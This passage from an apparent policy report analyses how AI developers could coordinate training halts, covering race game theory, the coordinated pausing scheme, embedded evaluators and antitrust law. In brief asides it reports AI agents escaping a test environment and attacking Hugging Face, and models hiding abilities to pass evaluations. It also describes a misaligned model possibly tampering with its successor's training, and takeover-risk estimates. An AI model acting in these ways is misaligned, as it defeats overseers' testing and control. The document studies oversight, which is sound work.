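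With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.3 before the rival has a reason to overtake, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. One reason, in the two-team case, is that when the teams discover they are almost equally capable, *d* is close to zero, and the leader can stay ahead only if its level of safety is also close to zero.

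This result does not necessarily count against the disclosures of 2026, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, because the teams in the model learn only about capability. They cannot make agreements, check whether a rival has halted or respond to what it did. Knowing that a rival has really stopped could be reassuring, even if knowing that it is close could be dangerous. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, that there is one race with one winner, and that no government can intervene.

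The most important assumption here is that the developers race only once. In practice, developers release models every few months, and a company that exploits a rival's halt may face a less trusting rival next time. Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and, if either ever cheats, both release in every later round. Let *q* be the chance that each round is followed by another. Halting for as long as the game lasts is worth 4/(1 − *q*) on average. Cheating at once is worth 5 + 2*q*/(1 − *q*), because it brings 5 in the first round and 2 in each later one. Halting is worth more if *q* is above 1/3.

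If one developer could gain a permanent lead in a single round, the others might have no comparable later round in which to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation would do little to deter it. Much of the disagreement about voluntary halts therefore depends on whether AI development will remain a series of contests or end in one decisive race.

### Contracts that bind only if everyone signs

A contract can remove the risk of halting alone. Suppose two developers can sign an enforceable agreement to halt that binds neither of them until both have signed. A developer that signs when its rival refuses remains free to release its model, so it loses nothing by signing. If both sign, both halt and each gets a payoff of 4.

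If both developers would release without a contract and get 2 each, then in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, signing never leaves a developer worse off than refusing, and it leaves it better off if the rival also signs. A developer cannot get 3 or 5 by refusing to sign and releasing while the contract obliges its rival to halt, because its refusal frees the rival too. Neither developer needs to be 2/3 confident in the other before signing. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding often works similarly, with backers paying only if enough others pledge money.

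In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that has signed still has a reason to cheat. Suppose that halting honestly is worth 4, while secretly continuing is worth 5 if nobody notices and 2 if someone does. If the probability of detection is *x*, cheating is worth 5(1 − *x*) + 2*x* on average, or 5 − 3*x*. This is less than 4 only if *x* is above 1/3.

If undetected cheating were worth 10, the chance of detection would have to be above 3/4 to deter it. A penalty that reduced the value of detected cheating from 2 to 0 would lower that threshold to 3/5. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for some weakness in detection, provided that cheating is detected before the cheater gains a lead that no penalty can undo. In the assurance game, cheating is worth at most 3, so nobody who has signed gains from it.

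The White House accord, the developers' most prominent joint text of 2026, does not make each signatory's promises depend on everyone joining. The signatories had less need for that condition, because a developer loses far less by monitoring its own models than by halting alone. The accord has no means of enforcement, and several executives at the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

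A pause contract that takes effect only when every developer has signed becomes harder to bring into force as the number of developers grows, because any one of them can block it. Four developers could instead agree that the contract binds once three have signed. Those three would then have to accept that the fourth might continue development, and each of the four developers would have a reason to hope that the other three signed without it.

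Anthropic's June condition includes developers in several countries, which makes it even harder to get every signature. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. In November he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help build trust, but it does not require anyone to pause.

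### Four developers

When developers watch one another and act in turn, the order in which they are willing to halt can matter more than how many want to. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his best-known example, each person in a crowd joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots, even though the rest of the crowd is the same.

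The same reasoning applies to four imaginary developers. Each will halt only once a certain number of the others have halted, and will resume if too few of them remain halted.

| Numbers | If nobody has halted yet | If all four have halted | If a developer with the highest number then leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | All halt, one after another | They stay halted | The other three stay halted |
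| 1, 1, 2, 3 | Nobody starts | They stay halted | The other three stay halted |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | Nobody starts | They stay halted | Everyone resumes |

The top two rows differ only in the first developer's number. If that developer will halt without waiting for anyone, all four end up halting. If it waits for just one other developer to halt, none of them halts, although a halt by all four would be stable if they could reach it.

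In a group with the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 3, a single halt can lead all four developers to halt. Suppose the developer with number 3 halts for its own reasons, perhaps after an accident. Both developers with number 1 then follow, and so does the developer with number 2. By the time the first developer has dealt with the accident, the three others have halted, which is enough for it to stay halted. One company's halt could in this way keep the others halted without any formal agreement.

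If each of four developers will halt only when the other three do, getting one to halt won't make the others follow. All four have to stop at once, and if one refuses or leaves, the others are free to continue. A contract that binds only if all four sign would let them start together, but any one of them could still block the pause by refusing to sign.

The effect of a departure also depends on which developer leaves. In the group with the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, the developer with number 3 can leave without affecting the rest. If the developer with number 0 leaves, the one with number 3 sees only two others halted and resumes. The developer with number 2 then sees only one other halted and resumes, which leaves the developer with number 1 as the only one halted, so it resumes too. The whole arrangement can therefore depend on the company most willing to halt alone.

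In these terms, Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February raised its number in most situations. Under the earlier policy, a rival's carelessness could excuse Anthropic from halting only in an exceptional case, so its number was in effect 0. If other developers would have followed Anthropic into a halt, the change could prevent more than one company from halting, but it is unknown whether any would have followed.

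*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. The earlier number was therefore never completely fixed. A developer that seems willing to pause first may turn out to have a higher number when the time comes.

The number of other developers that must halt before a developer will do so probably also depends on the length of the halt. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks in 2026 without making the decision depend on a rival. Neither has offered to stop unconditionally for a year, and Anthropic's June statement suggests that it would wait for every developer at or near the frontier before a longer pause. The short halts are therefore weak evidence that developers would start a long one.

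Finally, developers often cannot see who else has halted, whereas people in Granovetter's crowd can see who has joined. If a company keeps its halt secret, as Anthropic at first did with its summer training pause, that halt does not count towards the number that another developer is waiting for.

### How the published clauses combine

The real promises are more complicated than a single number because they refer to rivals' safeguards and abilities as well as to whether rivals have halted. Some also become less strict when a rival acts.

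Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and a third developer all have models that can automate AI research, and that Anthropic and OpenAI can both show that the risks from theirs are contained. If the third developer can show this too, Anthropic must match its competitors' overall standard or delay. If the third developer then removes its safeguards, Anthropic no longer has strong evidence that *all* its competitors are careful, so a change by one developer is enough to end Anthropic's duty to match them.

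The same act may also loosen OpenAI's requirements. If the third developer's model is High or Critical under OpenAI's framework and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in the affected area, provided it meets its published conditions. A single careless developer can therefore remove a reason for one company to wait and let OpenAI reduce its safeguards, though neither company has to take advantage of this.

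The damage could persist even after the third developer, which started the problem, restores its safeguards. Suppose it does so a few months later, when OpenAI has already lowered its own safeguards. OpenAI's framework has no rule requiring it to raise them again. If OpenAI can no longer make a strong argument that its risks are contained, Anthropic's condition about all competitors still fails.

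If every close competitor stopped training for long enough to fall behind, Anthropic might be clearly in the lead and therefore have a duty to halt too.

Only a long training pause by every close rival seems likely to put Anthropic clearly in the lead. A two-week halt would rarely change the developers' ranking enough to do that. A release hold would probably not change the ranking at all, because a developer that withholds a highly capable model from customers still has the model.

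Halts by Anthropic's rivals would also affect how long Anthropic had to wait. Suppose it is four months ahead and regards a lead of more than two months as significant (the policy gives no figure). If its rivals keep working while it delays, after about two months its lead will have shrunk to two months, and the duty to delay will end even if the model is no safer. If its rivals also halt, its lead does not shrink, and Anthropic must wait until it can make the safety argument or until they resume and narrow the lead to two months.

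Mowshowitz summarised the policy as committing Anthropic to safety only when it is in the lead. His summary understates the clause about all competitors, which can also require a delay, but it holds in practice whenever at least one competitor is careless or secretive.

Even if OpenAI copied Anthropic's clause about strong safety measures word for word, the two companies might not have to halt. If they were level, with no other close competitors, and neither could show that its risks were contained, the clause's condition would fail for both and neither would have a duty to delay. If both could show this, each would have to keep up with the other on safety. Good and bad behaviour can therefore each sustain itself, as in the assurance game.

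Under the two companies' existing clauses, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and OpenAI may loosen its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival is careless. If neither can tell what a competitor is doing, Anthropic is free to continue, while OpenAI must keep its usual standard.

A careful rival that wanted Anthropic to wait would therefore have to publish convincing evidence of its own safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, where it hopes developers will avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom by investing in "legible demonstrations" that they prioritise safety. This evidence would have to be persuasive without revealing so much about a developer's capabilities that it encouraged rivals to speed up.

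The companies may also disagree about the same evidence. Anthropic looks for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, while OpenAI looks for safeguards comparable to its own. Each could conclude in good faith that the other falls short. Anthropic would then have no duty to match OpenAI, and OpenAI might consider itself free to use its adjustment clause. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

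## How would an agreed joint halt start, be checked and end?

An agreed joint halt could start when one developer's model failed a test that all participants had accepted in advance. Inspectors would then check that everyone had stopped, and someone named in the agreement would decide when work could resume. The developers have announced no such arrangement, but a 2023 proposal describes one in some detail. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in could do part of the checking.

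### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme in September 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working with them, test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
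4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and tightens the controls around it.
5. Work resumes once an agreed safety threshold has been reached.

A model fails the tests if its abilities exceed a danger threshold, which Alaga and Schuett did not try to specify. They wanted the threshold to be high, because stopping several companies is a drastic step, but not so high that a dangerous model could pass. Each new failure would start a new halt, whereas a general moratorium applies regardless of test results.

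The halt would extend beyond the failed model. Participating developers could not release the weights of any frontier model. They would also restrict access to models similar to the failed one that customers already use, and stop publishing research that could help others build such a model. Alaga and Schuett were less sure that developers should stop the research itself.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

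| Version | Who triggers the halt | Who must follow | What enforces it | Who allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | A developer that publishes a bad result | Nobody | Critics and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Collective agreement | An outside tester finds the failure and the developer notifies the others | All signatories | Contractual penalties, with an arbitrator for disputes | The signatories together |
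| Shared auditor | The auditor | Every developer that has hired the auditor | The contract, and the auditor's access to the models | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An auditor finds the failure, the developer reports it and the regulator alerts the others | Every developer the law covers | A regulator that can investigate and fine | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The halts of 2026 come closest to the public pressure version, in which developers have no obligations to one another. Alaga and Schuett preferred any of the other three versions. They doubted that developers would sign a binding agreement, and pointed out that a signatory could break it and pay the penalty. Penalties tied to revenue would make that more expensive. As a variation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could require its members to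 promise to pause.

Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. The same people would run the same tests on every developer, and they would be less biased than a company's own staff. But a halt could cost a developer billions of dollars in revenue, so each would have to trust the auditor and know that its main competitors had joined. Alaga and Schuett wanted a legal duty eventually, because it would secure the most compliance and involve an elected government. But a law would take time to pass, and companies could lobby to weaken it.

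Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the benefits of coordinated pausing. They cited a survey of 51 experts, in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities in their own models. This does not imply that the experts agreed rival developers should pause too.

### One failed test, handled in two ways

Suppose developers A, B and C have all hired the same auditor. The auditor tests A's unreleased model and finds that it could give a novice decisive help with a biological weapon. The auditor tells A to stop training the model and isolate it from other systems. On the same day, the auditor tells B and C that a model has failed a biology test, without explaining how A built it.

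The auditor has already examined the other companies' models and knows that B's newest is about as large as A's and was trained on similar data, while C's is much smaller. B therefore has to stop training its model and restrict access to it, but C can carry on. The auditor and A trace the dangerous ability to a collection of scientific papers used late in training. A removes the papers, retrains the model and adds a filter for biological questions. The auditor then sets tests that are harder and more varied than the one A failed, because Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold should be higher for restarting than for stopping. B's model passes after five weeks and A's after seven.

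If A handles the same result alone, an internal committee studies it and A's chief executive decides whether to stop training or to continue because A's safeguards are good enough. B hears nothing unless A publishes. B goes on training with the same papers and could release its model before anyone has run on it the test that A's model failed. A knows this, so it has a reason to keep its halt short, and it restarts when its own leadership is satisfied.

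Halting alone has some advantages. A developer can do it within hours, without sharing its secrets, and without disrupting anyone else's work if the result turns out to be a false alarm. It can also warn its rivals without any agreement. OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August gave other developers such a warning, though they had no duty to act on it.

### What the participants would have to settle

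Companies whose own models have not failed are likely to resist any rule that stops them. Alaga and Schuett defended such a rule by arguing that similar models will probably develop similar abilities. A rival that continued might develop the same dangerous abilities a few weeks later. Its model might also have them already, and have passed because the test was poor or because the model hid what it could do.

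But a developer could lose revenue and time by pausing over an ability its model does not have. How many developers would have to pause depends on what counts as a similar model. Alaga and Schuett mentioned architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but left the definition to later research. A narrow definition would let nearly everyone continue, while a broad one could stop the whole industry because of one result.

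The case for a joint halt also depends on what caused the failure. An ability that comes from scale alone will probably appear in every model of that size. A weak test environment, like the one OpenAI's agents escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, is a good reason for rivals to inspect their own systems but a weaker reason to stop training.

A milder rule would give the other developers a few days to run the failed test on their own models and stop only those that failed or did not finish in time. A shared auditor could run the test quickly because it would already have access. The main drawback is that a model able to hide its ability might pass again.

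Developers could abuse a rule that also stops their rivals. The leading developer might dishonestly trigger a halt to hold the others back. If several auditors used different tests, a developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failure that gave it time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers. Faking a failure would probably take several teams, so someone might report it.

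The participants would also have to decide what a warning contains. If recipients learn only that a model somewhere has failed a test, they cannot tell which of their own models are similar. But a full account of how the developer produced the ability that caused the failure might help a careless rival reproduce it, and would reveal commercial secrets. Even learning that a rival has reached a new level of capability may encourage others to speed up.

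An auditor that knows all the models can avoid most of this problem by comparing them itself and telling each developer only what to stop. Without such an auditor, developers could disclose the kind of danger and the test that revealed it while withholding the method. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in December when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A public announcement reaches every developer, including those outside the agreement, but attackers also learn what to look for.

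Stopping releases alone would be the easiest rule to accept. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that, after Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A halt on releases would not restrict internal use, though. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor.

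However, a halt to all work on a model would also prevent developers from fixing it. The coordinated pausing scheme forbids fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model) in its second step but suggests it in the fourth as a way to make the model safer. An agreement would therefore need an exemption for safety work, which developers could exploit because some safety techniques also make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett proposed limiting the data and computing power for such work and capping any gain in capability. Anthropic's 14-day wait has such an exemption, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

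### How outsiders could check a halt

Customers notice at once if a developer withdraws a model, and anyone can see whether it has released one. Training and internal use are much harder to observe. Evidence about them has to come from people inside the company, records of what its computers did, or reports the company publishes.

Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic itself admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank supervisors answer to the state, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators.

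Evaluators need to be present during development because testing a model just before release comes too late for some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would like to do such work, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

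Inspectors can also check computing records. Training a frontier model occupies many chips for weeks, so an inspector can compare the chips a company has with the work it has logged for them. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, considers how companies might cheat. A company allowed only to serve customers could pay another firm to generate training data for it, or save its customers' conversations to train on later. The paper proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

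It expects embedded auditors and government enforcement to be enough within one country. An agreement between states would need stronger tools, such as devices that monitor the traffic between a data centre's machines, because a government could tamper with its own equipment or hide chips. This monitoring could expose users' private data unless engineers design it carefully.

An inspector must also confirm that the model a company tested is the one it is using. The version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators examined in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett suggested comparing hashes, which are short codes that are computed from a model's weights and change if the weights do. Another method is to give both versions the same secret questions and compare their answers.

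Whistleblowers can report what inspectors miss, and companies can publish measurements. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI released figures on how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, and that it proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A company that had stopped pretraining should show no further improvement. But a company could withhold its latest figures, and perplexity would miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The measure would be more useful if evaluators could confirm the figures.

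Evaluators with employee-like access could check whether a company has held off a training run, although critics of voluntary halts can rightly object that customers and rivals cannot. For example, Anthropic postponed its next model from November to January. Evaluators with such access could read the training schedule, see what the chips were doing in December and question the staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. Anthropic's evaluators can therefore presumably confirm the delay.

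Inspectors would find it harder to establish that the run would otherwise have started in November, since a company could announce a delay to a model that was not ready. An agreement can avoid this question by setting a fixed limit, for instance that no participant may start a pretraining run above a certain size before 1 March. Inspectors would then only have to check whether such a run had started. Participants could also register their planned runs with the evaluators in advance.

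How reliable the inspectors have to be depends, as in the earlier detection calculation, on how much a cheater could gain.

### How far access has gone since September

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access in September. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic's promise as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The two companies have since carried out their promises to different degrees.

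Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work with company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

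These terms followed a dispute over what reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. It now plans three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

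OpenAI's arrangements came a month later and are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An inspector would have to watch this kind of run during a training pause.

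Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The agreement limits them to certain claims, models and periods, and OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not because it would look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may publish its own conclusions and explain the limits of its work, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence it cites.

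Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI linked the pilot to the weaker White House accord rather than to that promise. In December Mowshowitz extended the criticism to AI companies generally, which he thought were holding back to protect their intellectual property. The published terms support his criticism of OpenAI. Anthropic has come much closer to its promise, although it withholds the architecture of its models.

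In 2023, Alaga and Schuett wanted a shared auditor and thought METR was the only organisation able to do the job. METR now works inside both companies, but its team at Anthropic works in isolation, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. Anthropic also withholds its architecture, partly because evaluators may work for other companies too. These precautions protect trade secrets but would prevent METR from comparing one company's failed model with another's. METR could still warn everyone by publishing a finding, but it would need a contractual right to notify rivals privately, and the reported terms do not include one. They also give METR no power to order a halt or approve a restart.

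The other signatories of the White House accord have promised less. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits.

### Who restarts first

In the imagined case above, B's model passed its tests two weeks before A's. Under separate restart conditions, B could resume work at once. This rewards a developer for fixing its model quickly, without making it wait for a slower rival. It also gives B a two-week advantage over A, which would grow if A's problem proved difficult. Alaga and Schuett expected that developers whose models had not failed would want to resume first. A developer that foresaw this might avoid searching hard for dangers in its own models.

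A common condition would keep everyone halted until all were ready. Nobody would gain from restarting first, and B would have a reason to share its solution with A. But one developer with a stubborn problem could hold up the rest, perhaps for so long that they left the agreement. A developer that was behind might be in no hurry to solve its problem. If the participants voted on when to restart, each would probably vote according to whether it was ready itself, which is a good reason to let an auditor decide.

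Participants could compromise by resuming work in stages. The auditor might let B resume small training runs immediately but delay the largest ones until A was ready or a month had passed. Each company could also restart its activities in order of risk, as OpenAI did in August when it moved Astra's workloads to more secure systems, starting with safety work. An inspector could check each stage before the next began.

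Staggering would also reduce the danger of a sudden jump. Developers barred from training large models can still improve their algorithms and prepare data. When the halt ends, they could apply these improvements at once and produce a much more capable model than expected. Alaga and Schuett concluded that a pause must slow research into new capabilities as well as releases. Limiting the size of the first training runs after the halt would give evaluators a chance to measure the effect of the stored improvements.

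The agreement must also say whether the halt ends on a fixed date or when the evidence is good enough. A date is easy to verify, but it can arrive before the problem is solved. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei has suggested checkpoints, where a model that reached a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go on sale. He also wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which combines the two approaches because a qualified agency could extend it.

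If a halt combines a deadline with an examination, the participants have to decide what happens if the examiner has reached no conclusion by the deadline. If work may resume by default, a developer can gain by delaying the examination. If the halt continues by default, a slow or overcautious examiner can keep the industry stopped indefinitely.

### Limits on pace within the United States

The AI Futures Project published its proposals a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. It wants standing limits that the US government would enforce and could tighten or loosen, instead of a halt that begins with a failed test. Rivals would then not need to notify one another or argue over whose models are similar. The group suggests introducing four options roughly in order, but would choose only one of the second and third.

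The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could require companies to use their computing power only to serve customers, or leave it idle. Companies would keep earning money from existing products but could not train new models. The group regards this as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.

The second option divides up each company's computing power. For example, at least 70% would go to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would have to publish nearly all of its safety code and results. An auditor would then not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share to improve its models would pay for all the work and give the benefits to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of experiments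 they had to publish, making the research less relevant to their real models. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the results were good.

Under the third option, companies could use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. That is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's present wait. Companies would normally release each model to the public before using it to help build its successors. The rule would slow progress most if AI were rapidly accelerating its own development, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect little slowdown.

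The last option would cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at a level such as 1% a month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk. The group derives the 1% figure from an illustrative scenario in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and careful regulation cuts it to 40%. Three companies that each ran an independent risk of 1% a month would reach a combined risk of about 40% in 17 months. The group calls the limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

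The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option in principle, because a company could continue at full speed if it made its systems safer. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because nobody can reliably measure such risks, companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are a cruder indicator of danger, but an auditor can measure them and apply the same rule to everyone.

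The proposals would bind only US companies. The group estimates that these companies lead Chinese developers by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on learning from American models. The United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. A domestic halt could therefore last about a year at most, while an international one might last for years. But if a long international halt collapsed, developers could use the large amounts of computing power left idle to advance very quickly.

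The group's members disagree about when strict limits should begin, but all of them want the limits in place by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. In July, some thought strict limits would already do good, while others expected them to make little difference or be only slightly useful that early. They all wanted the government and companies to try out moderate versions immediately, starting with a safety share of 5% to 20%. They also thought developers might be able to agree among themselves to adopt some of the limits.

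## May rivals lawfully agree to halt, and can governments make them?

A developer can lawfully hold back its own model for almost any reason, but if two rivals promise each other to do so, both may be breaking competition law, even if the danger is real. A law ordering both to halt would largely avoid this problem because they would not need an agreement. The European Union has some power to keep a model off its market, but the US Congress has not given officials a comparable general power.

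### Agreement and parallel conduct

In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits and harms to competition. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are the classic example, and a joint halt resembles one because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

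Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It lists limits on production, technical development and investment as examples. A joint pause on training would limit technical development, and an agreement to delay releases would limit supply.

Neither the US nor the European ban on collusion stops a company from acting independently, even if its rivals do the same thing in the same week. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs who complain of parallel conduct to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. The companies need not have signed anything, because a court may infer an agreement from private meetings or from conduct that would have hurt each company unless the others joined in. European law reaches somewhat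 further. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly cooperate to reduce the uncertainty of competing, even if they promise one another nothing.

The features that make a joint halt reliable also make it easier to challenge in court. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating all help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

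### How much a safety purpose counts

US courts have been unreceptive to the argument that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead expects courts to be suspicious of a similar argument about AI, even under the rule of reason, though he says they might be more lenient if the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers.

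Other lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He would defend them as ancillary restraints, meaning restrictions that support wider, lawful cooperation. This defence would probably suit a short halt attached to a joint testing programme better than an agreement only to halt.

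According to Clubic, John Bergmayer of the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. The companies could instead have emphasised writing safety protocols together and treated slower releases as a side effect.

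Article 101 exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that consumers would get a fair share, since they would benefit from an avoided catastrophe along with everyone else. They would have more trouble showing that a milder arrangement would not have worked, or that enough competition remained if every leading developer had stopped.

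A company might also refuse to join a halt it believed was lawful. Felstead notes that US plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, that consumers can bring class actions, and that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

### Separate halts, shared standards and signed promises

Suppose developer A announces that it is holding back a model because the model is too good at hacking. Developer B tests its own model and announces a similar hold a week later. This is normally lawful in the United States and the EU, and B's legal position is stronger if its records show that it would have halted anyway.

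Public statements can still create legal risk if they propose terms to a competitor. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to suggest how its only rival could help end a price war. The commission treated the invitation alone as unlawful, under a statute other than the Sherman Act.

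A pending lawsuit may show how this applies to AI. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their main evidence is that on 12 September Amodei called for coordination and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the July letter. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own.

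The quick succession of endorsements on 12 September helps the plaintiffs' case, but executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to restrict output. None of the four executives promised to stop a model that day, and the halts that followed began and ended separately. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. A federal judge dismissed a separate consumer case over Google's search agreements because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). AI subscribers may find it just as hard to identify the better model they would have had.

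A shared safety standard is easier to defend if it covers how to test models and leaves each company to decide when to release them. Lawfare lists jointly developed evaluations and cross red-teaming, in which developers attack one another's models to find weaknesses, among the ways companies could cooperate. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing information about vulnerabilities, incidents and defences to sharing cyber threat information, which US authorities said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Discussing models' capabilities, training investment or release dates is riskier because companies compete on them.

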